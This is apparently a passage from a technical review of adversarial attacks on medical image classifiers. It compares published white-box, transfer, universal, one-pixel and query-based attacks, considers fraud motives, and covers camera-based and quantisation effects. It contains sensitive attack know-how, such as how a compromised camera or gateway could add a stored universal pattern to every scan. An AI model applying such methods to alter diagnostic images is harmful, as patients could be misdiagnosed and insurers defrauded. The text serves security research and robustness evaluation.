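Applying any of these theories to a particular product requires facts about it that manufacturers seldom publish, such as its cut-off, its weights and how far its patients' scores usually are from the cut-off. In the linear example, the lesion's probability of malignancy fell from 0.82 to 0.385, and the label changed because the cut-off was 0.5. A screening device that referred every patient above 0.3, to avoid missing cancers, would still refer this one. To prevent the referral, an attacker would need to change each pixel by about 1.2 grey levels, instead of the 0.8 needed with a cut-off of 0.5.

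Whether a small change survives saving also depends on the file format. Ma and colleagues' perturbations of 0.3/255 are smaller than one grey level in an 8-bit image, so saving the image would round them away. They could exist only in the memory of the computer that runs the classifier. A 12-bit scan has finer steps, so the same change is nearly five levels and would survive. A laboratory result at 0.3/255 could therefore apply to a CT archive and be irrelevant to a phone that saves 8-bit photographs.

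The explanatory experiments also used public datasets and networks that the researchers had trained themselves. They give good reason to expect that an ordinary classifier in a medical device has nonrobust features that someone with full access could exploit. Measuring how large a perturbation a given device withstands requires attacking that device with its own resizing, compression and cut-off in place.

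## Laboratory attacks with full access to the classifier

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) brought adversarial perturbations to medical researchers' attention. The team fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on public datasets to build three two-class classifiers, modelled on the best-known medical systems of the time. The classifiers detected diabetic eye disease that needs referral in retinal photographs, collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up skin images. The team then attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.02, about five grey levels. Accuracy fell to 0% on all three tasks, from 91.0% on the retinal photographs, 94.9% on the X-rays and 87.6% on the skin images. The classifiers' average confidence rose from between 90% and 96% on unaltered images to 100% on altered ones, so a rule that sent low-confidence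 cases to a doctor would have caught none of the altered images.

Ma and colleagues later got almost the same result with ε = 1/255, but their X-ray classifier ranked patients little better than chance before the attack. Finlayson and colleagues' X-ray classifier had an AUC of 0.937, so poor performance before the attack cannot explain its collapse.

The team also tested adversarial patches, which are conspicuous coloured areas that cover part of the image. The attacker optimises a patch over the whole training set at many positions and angles, so the same patch works on any image. Patches cut accuracy to 0.3% or less on all three tasks. As a control, the team pasted in pieces of real images that the classifier had assigned to the wrong class with the most confidence. These did much less damage, leaving accuracy at 78.5%, 92.1% and 67.5%. The 92.1% for X-rays is misleading because most of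 the X-rays showed no collapsed lung, and the AUC fell to 0.539.

*Generalizability vs. Robustness* (Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues, 2018) compared networks by attacking them. On ordinary images, Inception-v4 and MobileNet sorted skin lesions into ten types with 81% and 80% accuracy, respectively. Averaged over three attacks, their accuracy fell to 63% and 56%. These drops are much smaller than those Finlayson and colleagues found, partly because most of the perturbations were generated using separately trained networks. With random noise that altered the images about as much, by a standard similarity score, accuracy was 76% and 65%.

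### The argument about fraud

Finlayson and colleagues wrote at least as much about motives for attack as about their experiments. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one estimate they cite put medical fraud at as much as $272 billion in 2011. Payment often depends on a diagnosis code, and some providers already choose whichever code pays most. The team predicted that insurers would respond by requiring an algorithm to confirm certain diagnoses from the image before paying, which would let anyone who could manipulate the algorithm's output influence payments.

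One of their examples is based on a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. If an insurer required a classifier to confirm that surgery was needed, a dermatologist like this could perturb each image until the classifier agreed. An insurer could perturb mildly abnormal retinal photographs so that fewer patients qualified for surgery. A drug company could make an algorithm report that tumours had shrunk during a trial. An eye doctor could have every patient classified as ill without touching a computer, by sticking a patch on the camera lens.

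The team argues that an insurer could catch a cheat who simply sent in another patient's image, because retinal photographs, X-rays and skin images are often as distinctive as fingerprints. The insurer could compare each image with the patient's earlier ones and with everything the provider had submitted before. A perturbed image would pass both checks because it still shows the right patient. If the cheat perturbed only borderline cases, on which specialists disagree anyway, a human reviewer would have little basis for calling the algorithm's answer wrong.

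This explains why someone might prefer a perturbation to a cruder forgery, but it doesn't show that anyone would need one. The payment rules in these examples were hypothetical, and the $272 billion is an estimate of all medical fraud, which was already common without adversarial images. A provider who can still overcharge by picking a different billing code has little reason to learn PGD. That changes only if an insurer makes payment depend on a classifier. The team also warned that hospitals replace software slowly, so a weakness could last for years after it is discovered. In 2013, for example, most US hospitals still used a disease-coding scheme published in 1978.

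### Two labels, several labels and several diseases

The 2018 attacks on X-rays and retinal photographs involved only two labels. In *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared tasks with different numbers of labels. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, to sort retinal photographs into two classes or four grades of disease, and skin images into two or three classes. Another classifier checked chest X-rays for 14 diseases at once, a multi-label task since a patient can have several. They attacked the classifiers using PGD with 20 steps of 1/255.

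| ε | Retina, 2 classes (accuracy) | Retina, 4 classes (accuracy) | Skin, 2 classes (accuracy) | Skin, 3 classes (accuracy) | Chest X-ray, 14 diseases (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 71.3% | 50.0% | 64.9% | 60.0% | 71.0% |
| 1/255 | 21.3% | 12.5% | 38.4% | 8.9% | 23.3% |
| 2/255 | 8.8% | 4.6% | 22.8% | 2.6% | 15.7% |
| 4/255 | 1.7% | 0.4% | 12.5% | 0.8% | 14.0% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.4% | 11.7% |

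Dong and colleagues conclude that classifiers with more than two classes lose more accuracy under attack. The results for skin images support this. At ε = 1/255, the two-class version kept 59% of its original accuracy and the three-class version kept 15%. One would expect this if each extra label gives the attacker another boundary to cross. For retinal photographs the figures were 30% and 25%, but with only 240 test images, the gap could be due to chance.

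The multi-label column uses a different measure, so it can't show whether multi-label classifiers are more fragile. The 23.3% result, far below the 50% expected from guessing, means the classifier usually scored a healthy patient higher than an ill one.

These classifiers also had low accuracy even before an attack. The two-class retinal version was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 91.0% for Finlayson and colleagues' classifier, though on a different dataset. A larger network, Wide-ResNet, was more accurate on unaltered images, at 63.7% on the four-class retinal task and 69.6% on the three-class skin task, but its accuracy also fell to 0% on both at ε = 8/255.

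### Attacks on newer networks

Many recent medical classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and weigh every patch against every other. Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, attacked MIL-VT, a vision transformer that grades diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale. They changed a photograph until the network's internal representation of it matched that of another patient's photograph with a different grade, rather than raising the loss directly. With ε = 0.02, accuracy fell from 81.3% to between 5% and 6%. Allowing changes five times as large made almost no difference because the smaller changes already matched the representations closely.

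On a second retinal dataset, with only "normal" and "diseased" as labels, the same attack reduced accuracy from 87.2% to 27%. The attack copies the summary of a target photograph, so if the classifier mislabels the target, it gives the altered image the same label. With only two labels, the wrong label for the target is the correct one for the altered image, so the remaining 27% should not be read as resistance. An attack aimed directly at the label might well have reduced accuracy further.

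It isn't clear whether transformers are more fragile than older convolutional networks. *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025) reports that a skin-disease transformer fell to 27.6% under attack, below the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and VGG16. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Chest X-Ray Classification* (2026) compares both kinds of network on X-rays of healthy people and of patients with tuberculosis or COVID-19. Before the attacks, every network was more than 96% accurate on the larger of two datasets. Under attacks with ε = 0.02, the convolutional DenseNet121 kept an F1 score of 0.42 to 0.47, while some transformer scores fell to 0.07. (F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive calls that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) But the paper's discussion describes the transformers as slightly more robust than the convolutional networks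 on the same dataset, so the paper supports neither ranking.

Much larger models have the same weakness. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports that vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, dropped to about 25% or 26% accuracy under PGD when fine-tuned on ordinary medical images. Pathology foundation models, which learn general features from huge collections of tissue images, are vulnerable even to a single fixed perturbation added to every image, according to *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025).

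### How the set-up changes the result

Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, attacked a DenseNet121 that classifies chest X-rays as COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal. With ε = 0.021, accuracy fell from 89.3% to 62.0%. Finlayson and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% with nearly the same ε. The newer classifier may be no more robust, because Gabriel and Yusuf used a one-step attack and Finlayson and colleagues used 20 steps. The one-step attack needed ε = 0.3, or 77 grey levels, to reduce accuracy to about a third, the level expected from random guessing among three labels. Anyone would notice a change that large.

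FGSM takes one large step, which can overshoot. In Dong and colleagues' four-class retinal task, it left 9.2% accuracy at ε = 4/255 but 20.4% at ε = 8/255. True robustness cannot rise with the budget, because the larger budget permits every change that the smaller one does, so FGSM must have missed effective perturbations at 8/255. PGD found them, leaving 0.4% accuracy at the smaller budget and 0% at the larger. PGD can also stall. In the two-class skin column of the table, accuracy under PGD levels off at 12.8%, while the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which targets the gap between the scores for the right and wrong labels, left only 2.1%.

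The same check casts doubt on some recent comparisons. Pal and colleagues ran FGSM, PGD and C&W alongside their own image-generator attack on three networks. For a ResNet used to detect collapsed areas of lung, FGSM lowered the AUC from 0.756 to 0.733, while PGD lowered it only to 0.745. With the same budget and enough well-chosen steps, PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM. If the conventional attacks were poorly tuned, the generator's lead over them is weak evidence that it is a stronger attack.

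A reported ε can be ambiguous because it may apply to pixel values before or after they are rescaled. Before an image enters a network, most software subtracts an average from each pixel value and divides by a standard deviation, typically about 0.225 on the scale from 0 to 1. An attack that changes the rescaled values by 0.02 changes the original pixels by only about 0.0045, or roughly one grey level. Two papers could therefore both report ε = 0.02 while one allowed pixel changes more than four times as large as the other.

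Image size also complicates comparisons. Shams and colleagues used retinal photographs of 384 by 384 pixels in three colours, so the attack could adjust 442,368 numbers. A standard colour MedMNIST image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2,352. Enlarging a small image before attacking it gives the attacker many more numbers to change but adds no anatomical detail. The Shams and MedMNIST results also differ in disease, network and attack, so comparing them can't show how much size matters.

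The attack's success rate also depends on which images researchers count. In the four-class retinal task at ε = 1/255, the classifier mislabelled 87.5% of all attacked images, but only about 75% of those it had classified correctly before the attack.

In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) attacked a network that rates, from 0 to 3, how confident a human observer would be that a CT scan of a plastic test object contains a small insert. FGSM changed up to 75% of the ratings. The researchers measured success against the network's own earlier ratings instead of the truth, so a change from "probably present" to "certainly present" counts as a success. The 75% figure is therefore not a rate of missed disease.

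### Whether a small budget means an invisible change

Researchers usually defend a small ε by saying that a doctor would not see the difference. Finlayson and colleagues judged all their PGD images to be imperceptibly different at ε = 0.02, and Gabriel and Yusuf say the same of theirs at 0.021, but both groups relied on their own impressions. Shams and colleagues used SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. Their altered retinal photographs averaged 0.97 against the originals, but also scored 0.76 against the photographs of the other patients whose diagnoses they imitated. Because SSIM can be this high for two different people's eyes, it is a poor guide to whether a small lesion has survived.

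Pal and colleagues object to any pixel budget because a small numerical change need not resemble anything a scanner or a body would produce. In their X-rays, FGSM left obvious grain across the whole image and PGD left fainter patterns over the lungs. The average SSIM was 0.52 for FGSM and 0.81 for PGD, compared with 0.91 for their image generator. The objection is sound, but their evidence for the generator is limited. They report a clinician's assessment only for the generated images, so the paper doesn't show how often FGSM or PGD would have changed a diagnosis. They also say the assessment needs to be repeated with several radiologists.

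Whether an attack is visible also depends on how the doctor views the image. Radiologists rarely look at all 4,096 levels of a 12-bit CT scan at once. If a radiologist spreads 400 of them across the screen's full brightness range to see soft tissue more clearly, a shift of 64 levels (ε = 4/255) becomes 16% of that range and could be plain to see. An attack on the 8-bit copy that software makes after this adjustment would shift each pixel by only 1.6%. The same ε can therefore be visible or invisible depending on whether the attacker applies it before or after the adjustment.

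A perturbation budget also excludes some changes that could do harm. A patch on a camera lens changes the image by more than any small ε, but it might go unnoticed for weeks in a clinic where nobody looks at the photographs.

### Worst cases and ordinary faults

White-box attacks measure the worst change within a budget. Most images that go wrong in a hospital do so for duller reasons, such as a patient who moves or a microscope that is out of focus. Probabilistic robustness is the chance that a classifier's answer stays correct when such a change happens at random:

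PR(x, γ) = E[ 1{f(x + δ) = y} ]

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, and δ is a random change no larger than γ. The expression 1{…} equals 1 when the classifier f is right and 0 when it is wrong, and E is the average over the random changes. The adversarial definition is the same except that it uses the result for the worst δ instead of the average result.

Robustness to deliberate attacks and robustness to random noise can differ greatly. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of everyday photographs. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 0%, but its probabilistic robustness under random noise of up to 0.03 per pixel was 97.64%. Harmful changes existed for every photograph, but random noise rarely produced one.

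This undercuts a claim by Gabriel and Yusuf. They note that compression and scanner calibration alter pixels by about as much as their attack did, and infer that clinical AI may already be in its "adversarial danger zone" in routine use. But the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect unless its direction is also known. Routine faults can cause errors, but researchers have to apply those faults to measure the errors.

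Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, did this in July 2026 for the tissue slides in PathMNIST. They trained a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 and applied six kinds of corruption, including blur, altered staining and changes in brightness. Some of the results were:

| Corruption | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.20% | 40.74% |
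| Defocus | 66.03% | 72.32% |
| Brighter image | 62.84% | 67.91% |
| Darker image | 76.83% | 77.03% |
| Colour saturation | 77.03% | 76.89% |

The team compares these figures with the ResNet-18's 90.68% accuracy on clean images and calls them substantially lower. This comparison slightly understates the damage. Under the *PRBench* protocol, which the team followed, probabilistic robustness covers only images that the classifier gets right to begin with, so a classifier that no corruption affected would score 100%. For motion blur, the ResNet-18 kept its correct answer on 40.20% of the images it had classified correctly, or about 36% of all the images.

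Mouton and colleagues' ordinary network scored essentially zero on the same dataset under AutoAttack. That figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to let a stranger alter the slides, and an estimate of how often blur occurs doesn't help with that decision. A laboratory manager who wants to know how many slides a shaky microscope will spoil needs the probabilistic figure and an estimate of how often the microscope shakes. If 2% of slides had this much motion blur, the ResNet-18 would misclassify about 1.2% of the slides it would otherwise get right. The study behind the probabilistic figure doesn't report how often such blur occurs, and its results also depend on how severe the team made each corruption.

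A classifier that withstands ordinary image corruption can still lose most of its performance under attack. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, tested compact networks on seven MedMNIST datasets, with only 50 training images per class. Their own transformer kept 92% of its clean performance under noise, blur, compression, changes in brightness and contrast, and blanked-out areas, but only 18% under PGD, averaged over budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Another network, ABMIL, kept 30% under PGD but started from a lower clean score, for example 0.23 on blood-cell images, compared with 0.60 for the transformer.

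General ability also does not guarantee stable performance under ordinary faults. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) covers 40 kinds of realistic image damage. When vision-language models answered questions about the damaged images, the specialised medical models lost less than 20% of their performance, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model that Google has since superseded, lost 54%.

### From a weakness to an attack

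When a white-box attack reduces accuracy to 0%, it proves that for every test image, some change within the budget causes a misclassification. The accuracy figure does not measure how likely an attack is, which depends on whether the same person has a motive, the means to alter images and access to the classifier's parameters.

In Finlayson and colleagues' examples, an attacker rarely has the motive, control of the images and the classifier's parameters all at once. The dermatologist has the motive and the images, but the insurer runs the classifier. The drug company controls its trial scans, but would have the parameters only if the regulator used a public model or handed them over. An insurer that ran its own classifier would have all three, but could refuse more claims by raising the cut-off for a positive result, without altering any image. A hospital technician with full control of an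 AI server could likewise change the answer after the classifier produced it.

A perturbation is most useful to someone who supplies images to a classifier that another organisation runs and protects. That person usually won't have the classifier's parameters unless the developer has published them. Many developers fine-tune a public network, as Shams and colleagues did with MIL-VT, so an outsider may be able to download a closely related network but not the classifier itself.

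## Laboratory attacks with limited access to the classifier

An attacker without access to the parameters of a sealed diagnostic device has to use a substitute network or repeated queries. Both methods work in the laboratory, but their success depends heavily on what the attacker knows or can guess.

### Why perturbations transfer

Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to nonrobust features that separately trained networks share. A pair of linear classifiers shows how much they need to share. Suppose the device has weights w and the attacker's substitute has weights v. If the attacker chooses each pixel's change by the sign of its weight in v, the device's score changes by

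−ε w·sign(v)

The attacker's change to a pixel lowers the device's score where w and v have the same sign and raises it where their signs differ. If all the weights in w have the same magnitude and the signs agree at a fraction p of the pixels, the score falls 2p − 1 times as far as in a white-box attack. In the earlier example, a white-box attacker had to shift each pixel by about 0.76 grey levels to change a lesion's label. If the signs agree at 60% of the pixels, the attacker needs 3.8 levels, five times as much, but the attack still moves the score about 45 times as far as random noise of the same size.

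Experiments suggest the same is true of deep networks, even though they are not linear. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, cite a finding by Tramèr and colleagues that the decision boundaries of different networks are, on average, closer to each other than to the images. A perturbation that pushes an image across one network's boundary will therefore often push it across another's.

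### Shared pretraining and shared data

Bortsova and colleagues tested which similarities between the two networks matter most. Their attacker could neither query the target nor see its parameters, and could change each pixel by up to about 2.5 grey levels. The targets detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, 14 diseases on chest X-rays, and cancer spread in lymph-node slides. The table gives the target's AUC, averaged over FGSM and PGD attacks and over two network designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. "Pretrained" means both networks were first trained on ImageNet photographs.

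| Target and substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Pretrained, same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Pretrained, different designs | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Not pretrained, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Not pretrained, same design | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Not pretrained, different designs | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

An AUC of 0.00 means that the retinal classifier scored practically every ill patient below every healthy one, although the attacker had no access to it. Pretraining helped the attacker most on the retinal task, where it also improved the classifier most. On the slides, it did not improve the classifier and made the attack less effective. The attacker also has to match the target's pretraining. When only the target was pretrained, the retinal AUC stayed at 0.80 even though both networks had the same design.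 In practice, an attacker can easily guess that the target was pretrained on ImageNet, because this is common.

To test the effect of training data, the team split each collection into two halves with no patients in common. When the target and substitute were retinal networks of the same design without pretraining, attacks made with a substitute trained on the target's own images cut the target's AUC from 0.86 to 0.44. Training the substitute on the other half of the collection cut the AUC to 0.56, and using only half of those images cut it to 0.75. Keeping training data private therefore gives some protection, but less to a pretrained network. The AUC of a pretrained retinal classifier trained on only about 3,900 images fell from 0.88 to 0.13 when the substitute was trained on ten times as many images from other patients.

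Bortsova and colleagues conclude that black-box perturbations became visible before they were highly effective, so medical systems "may not be very easy to attack". This conclusion is based on results from networks without pretraining. In the pretrained retinal networks, attacks with the same small budget reversed the ranking, and the researchers could hardly see the changes. They recommend that developers consider unusual designs, private data and training from scratch, provided performance does not suffer much. On the retinal task, however, training from scratch lowered the AUC from 0.94 to 0.86 even without an attack.

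### Success and image quality

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, examined whether the visible damage to an image predicts the success of an attack. They attacked four convolutional networks and three transformers on PathMNIST, DermaMNIST, RetinaMNIST and CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, four other iterative attacks and an ensemble attack, with perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. In white-box attacks, average success rates were 93% to 94% for the convolutional networks and at least 99.5% for the transformers. In transfer attacks, they were 76% to 79% for the convolutional networks and 91% to 93% for the transformers.

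Attack success was almost unrelated to image quality. Its correlation was −0.11 with SSIM, −0.04 with the signal-to-noise ratio and 0.03 with the overall size of the perturbation. Curl and colleagues conclude that researchers should report image quality alongside success, which is sensible regardless of the correlation.

However, the experiment is poor evidence about medical classifiers because the networks had only their ImageNet weights and had never been trained on the medical images. Curl and colleagues count any wrong label after the perturbation as a success, but a network not trained for the diagnosis would mislabel most patients anyway. This could explain why the success rate barely changed while the perturbation budget grew sixteenfold. If the success rate stays flat while larger budgets degrade the image, the correlation between success and image degradation has to be close to zero.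 Bortsova and colleagues, who did train their networks, found that larger budgets clearly made attacks more effective. On the lymph-node slides, raising the PGD budget sixfold lowered the AUC from 0.73 to 0.36.

The ensemble attack reached 92% in the transfer setting, compared with about 81% for each of the others, but this result should also be interpreted with caution. The attack combined gradients from every network in the same family, and the targets belonged to that family, so it appears to have used the target's own gradients. The team did not test perturbations from convolutional networks on transformers, or the reverse.

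### Attacks confined to the lesion

Most transfer attacks alter the whole image, but *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) alters only the diseased area, on the reasoning that different classifiers rely on similar features there. One network outlines the lesion, and a second generates a perturbation inside the outline. The second network is trained to raise the substitute classifier's loss and disturb the features that count most towards the correct label, while preserving fine texture. Once trained, it generates each perturbation in a single pass.

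With seven types of skin lesion, LatAtk succeeded on an average of 55% of images across 16 combinations of substitute and target classifiers, compared with 23% for PGD. With five grades of diabetic eye disease it averaged 90%, although transferred FGSM reached 80%. When the skin classifiers only had to separate benign from malignant lesions, LatAtk's average fell to 37%, less than two percentage points above SMIA, an older medical attack. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to less distinct boundaries after they merged the classes. A simpler explanation is that changing the label from one benign lesion to another counts as a success only with seven labels. The 37% figure is more relevant to an app that tells people whether to see a doctor.

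The size of the perturbation is unclear, because the paper gives the maximum as both 0.01 and 0.1, or roughly 3 and 26 grey levels. One comparison also looks wrong, because the paper reports that VMI-FGSM, an iterative variant of FGSM, fooled ResNet50 on exactly 57.81% of skin images with each of three substitute models. Li and colleagues used SSIM to judge how well the changes were hidden. Its weaknesses matter more here than elsewhere because all the changes fall on the part of the image that a dermatologist examines.

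Transfer attacks also work on models that describe images in words. *When Background Matters* (2026) describes an attack on medical vision-language models that works partly by shifting the model's attention. Three medical interns rated its effect on the models' text at 3.94 on average, against 3.3 and 3.1 for two earlier attacks, but it took longer to compute.

### One pattern for every patient

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, built such patterns with full access to the classifier. They started with a blank pattern, went through the training images in random order, and added an FGSM step to the pattern for each image. They limited the pattern's total size to about 10 grey levels per pixel for skin images and chest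 X-rays, and 15 for optical coherence tomography (OCT), which scans the retina in cross-section.

Against Inception V3, the pattern changed the label of 90% of skin images, 74% of OCT scans and 80% of X-rays. Random patterns of the same size changed 12%, 3% and 3%. The team could also choose which label the network assigned. One pattern made the network classify 96% of X-rays as normal. Half the patients in the test set had pneumonia, so the network must have missed at least 92% of the pneumonia cases.

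A universal pattern suits an attack from a compromised camera or gateway. To run 20-step PGD, the device would need a copy of the classifier and would have to compute 20 gradients for every patient. With a universal pattern, it only has to add a stored number to each pixel value, and the attacker does not need to know anything about the next patient. A colour pattern of 299 by 299 pixels, the size Hirano and colleagues used, has 268,203 numbers and would fit in about a quarter of a megabyte.

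The pattern must line up with the pixels that reach the network. Hirano and colleagues added the pattern after resizing the images, whereas a camera would add it before any resizing or cropping. A clinic would notice if every patient suddenly tested healthy, so a careful attacker would leave most images unchanged.

Later attacks required less preparation. Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, found universal patterns using only the classifier's outputs. They used hill climbing, a search that makes small changes and keeps those that help. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, still needed the classifier's parameters but no medical images. They computed patterns from 100,000 everyday photographs, and these changed about 80% of Inception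 V3's labels on skin images and 50% on X-rays. Under attack, the network classified most X-rays as normal, so the labels that changed were mainly those of patients with pneumonia. Training the classifier from scratch made the patterns less effective but did not stop them.

### Single pixels and repeated queries

Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, changed one, two or three pixels and put no limit on how much each could change. They used differential evolution rather than trying every position and colour, which for one pixel in a 224 by 224 image would mean about 842 billion possibilities. For a greyscale image, the search starts with 100 random guesses, each a position and a brightness. To make a new guess, it takes one old guess and adds half the difference between two others. It then queries the classifier and keeps the new guess if it does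 better than the one it would replace. With up to 100 rounds, an image could need about 10,000 queries. The search took just under three minutes for an average greyscale image.

The success rates for a single pixel on ResNet50 depended strongly on the direction of the error:

| Images | Healthy to diseased | Diseased to healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia X-rays | 64% | 0% |
| OCT scans | 62% | 0% to 3% |
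| COVID-19 X-rays | 21% | 1.5% to 4% |

Changing three pixels made little difference. Part of the gap comes from the set-up, because an attack on a healthy OCT or COVID-19 image could produce any disease label, while an attack on a diseased image had to produce "normal". The pneumonia classifier was also biased before any attack. It labelled 35% of healthy X-rays as pneumonia, which suggests that many other healthy X-rays lay close to the decision boundary. On skin images, the attack success rate ranged from 4% for ordinary moles to 80% for dermatofibroma, a benign growth. Of 100 melanomas, 11 were misclassified as ordinary moles.

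Results were much worse on a set of X-rays with 14 possible diseases, where the attack changed the classification of 156 of 400 diseased images to "normal". Tsai and colleagues had left healthy X-rays out of the training, and the classifier reported "normal" whenever every disease scored below 50%, so an attacker often had to lower only one score. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* (Apostolidis and Papakostas, 2022) cites an experiment by Paul and colleagues on lung scans in which a one-pixel attack lowered accuracy by only 2% to 3%, while white-box FGSM lowered it by 36%.

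Attacks that may change every pixel succeed more often and need fewer queries. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) lists a 99.8% success rate and an average of 401 queries for Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, with changes of up to 13 grey levels. Square Attack needs the classifier's scores, but *ADBA* (2024) describes an attack that needs only the final label and reports more than 99% success with fewer than 800 queries on average. With a cap of 1,000 queries, that attack succeeded about 90% of the time. According to *FP-ZOO*, some older methods often needed hundreds of thousands of queries. These tests used everyday photographs, so the query counts for medical classifiers may differ.

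Whether 800 queries is a lot depends on the system. The hospital service that Chatterjee and colleagues describe took 2.8 minutes to return each result. At that speed, 800 queries in sequence would take about 37 hours and send 800 near-identical scans through the archive. On a phone app that returns each result in a second, the same attack would take about 13 minutes. *An Optimized Black-Box Adversarial Simulator Attack Based on Meta-Learning* notes that an operator can block such attacks by limiting or refusing queries.

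Digital watermarks, which hide patient details in an image to protect against forgery, can cause classification errors without a search over pixels. Apostolidis and Papakostas used them to lower the accuracy of COVID-19 detection on CT scans by almost 50%. For each watermark strength and length, they report the most harmful of 81 positions, so an attacker would need many queries to do as well. A hospital that watermarks its own images could still cause some of these errors by accident.

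### Attacks through the camera

A perturbation placed in front of the lens has to survive the effects of focus, lighting, sensor noise and any compression by the phone or camera. Few researchers have tested this on medical images. According to Apostolidis and Papakostas, Kügler and colleagues drew dots and lines on skin with pen or acrylic paint. Such marks are large and dark enough to show up in a photograph, but anyone who looks at the skin can also see them.

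Finlayson and colleagues added their patches to image files, where every edge stayed sharp. The sticker they imagined on a camera lens would be far out of focus and appear as a soft blur, so an attacker would have to design the patch to account for the blur.

Outside medicine, Stein, Hazan and Stern (2025), in *Invisible CMOS Camera Dazzling for Conducting Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, aimed a pulsed light at a camera with the type of sensor found in phones. Such a sensor records an image row by row, so each pulse affects only some rows. People nearby do not notice the light if the attacker sets it correctly, but the attacker must balance success against concealment when choosing the share of time it is on. A phone held above the skin might be vulnerable to this attack. A dermatoscope pressed against the skin, with its own lamp, would keep out most of the light. None of these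 experiments shows that a pattern of a few grey levels would survive being recorded by a medical camera. Until someone tests that, software that alters the image after the sensor has recorded it is the more plausible threat.

### What the attacker still needs

Hirano and colleagues measured the effect of limited access most directly, by testing the same pattern on different networks. In one version, a pattern computed on Inception V3 changed 92% of that network's labels on skin images, 82% on X-rays and 70% on OCT scans. On networks of other designs, it changed about 45%, 10% and 2%, respectively. Perturbations computed for each image tend to transfer better, and *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* reports typical misclassification rates of 60% to 80%. But that range doesn't reliably predict the effect on a particular device. When Bortsova and colleagues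 attacked an X-ray classifier that had not been pretrained, using a substitute with a different design that was trained on different patients, the classifier's AUC fell only from 0.75 to 0.65.

Even these weaker results depend on the attacker knowing a lot about the target. Li and colleagues trained their substitutes and targets on the same public images, and leave attacks without such knowledge to future work. Bortsova and colleagues used two halves of one collection, with the same sources and labelling. A manufacturer's private images might come from different cameras and patients. In both experiments, the same team prepared the images for both networks, so the attacker also knew exactly how the target resized and scaled its input. Query attacks also require the device to keep answering the attacker's queries.

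Average success rates can also understate the risk from an attacker who can try more than once. A saboteur who alters a scan on its way to the classifier usually has one chance, but a dishonest clinic that submits its own images and sees the results could respond to each failure by computing a new perturbation on a different substitute model, and only one has to work.

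## Experiments on compressed and federated models for connected devices

A phone or portable microscope has much less memory and computing power than a hospital server, so developers compress the classifiers that run on it. Hospitals that are not allowed to pool their patients' images sometimes train a shared classifier through federated learning. Compression changes the classifier that an attacker has to fool, and federated learning gives every participant a copy of the model. Most of the extra robustness that compressed classifiers appear to show in some experiments disappears when the attack is adapted to the compressed model.

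### Storing a network in 8-bit integers

Neural networks usually store each number in 32 bits. Quantisation to 8 bits replaces it with one of 256 integers, from −128 to 127, and so cuts storage to about a quarter. The conversion needs a scale S, the gap between neighbouring levels, and a zero-point Z, the integer that stands for zero:

S = (xₘₐₓ − xₘᵢₙ) / 255

Z = round(−128 − xₘᵢₙ/S)

q = round(x/S) + Z

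Here x is the original number, xₘᵢₙ and xₘₐₓ are the ends of its range, and q is the stored integer. If q falls outside the permitted range, the software sets it to the nearest limit. The original number is approximately S(q − Z).

Suppose the values in one layer run from −1 to 4.1. Then S is 0.02 and Z is −78. The number 0.737 is 36.85 steps above zero, which rounds to 37, so the software stores −41. Converting back gives 0.74, an error of 0.003.

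Quantisation rounds the values in a network, which can erase a perturbation or enlarge it. If every number between 0.73 and 0.75 becomes 0.74, a perturbation that moves a value from 0.737 to 0.745 disappears. One that moves a value from 0.749 to 0.751 becomes a jump from 0.74 to 0.76, ten times as large. In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) observed that quantisation absorbed some small perturbations and amplified some larger ones in networks built for microcontrollers, the tiny processors in sensors and appliances.

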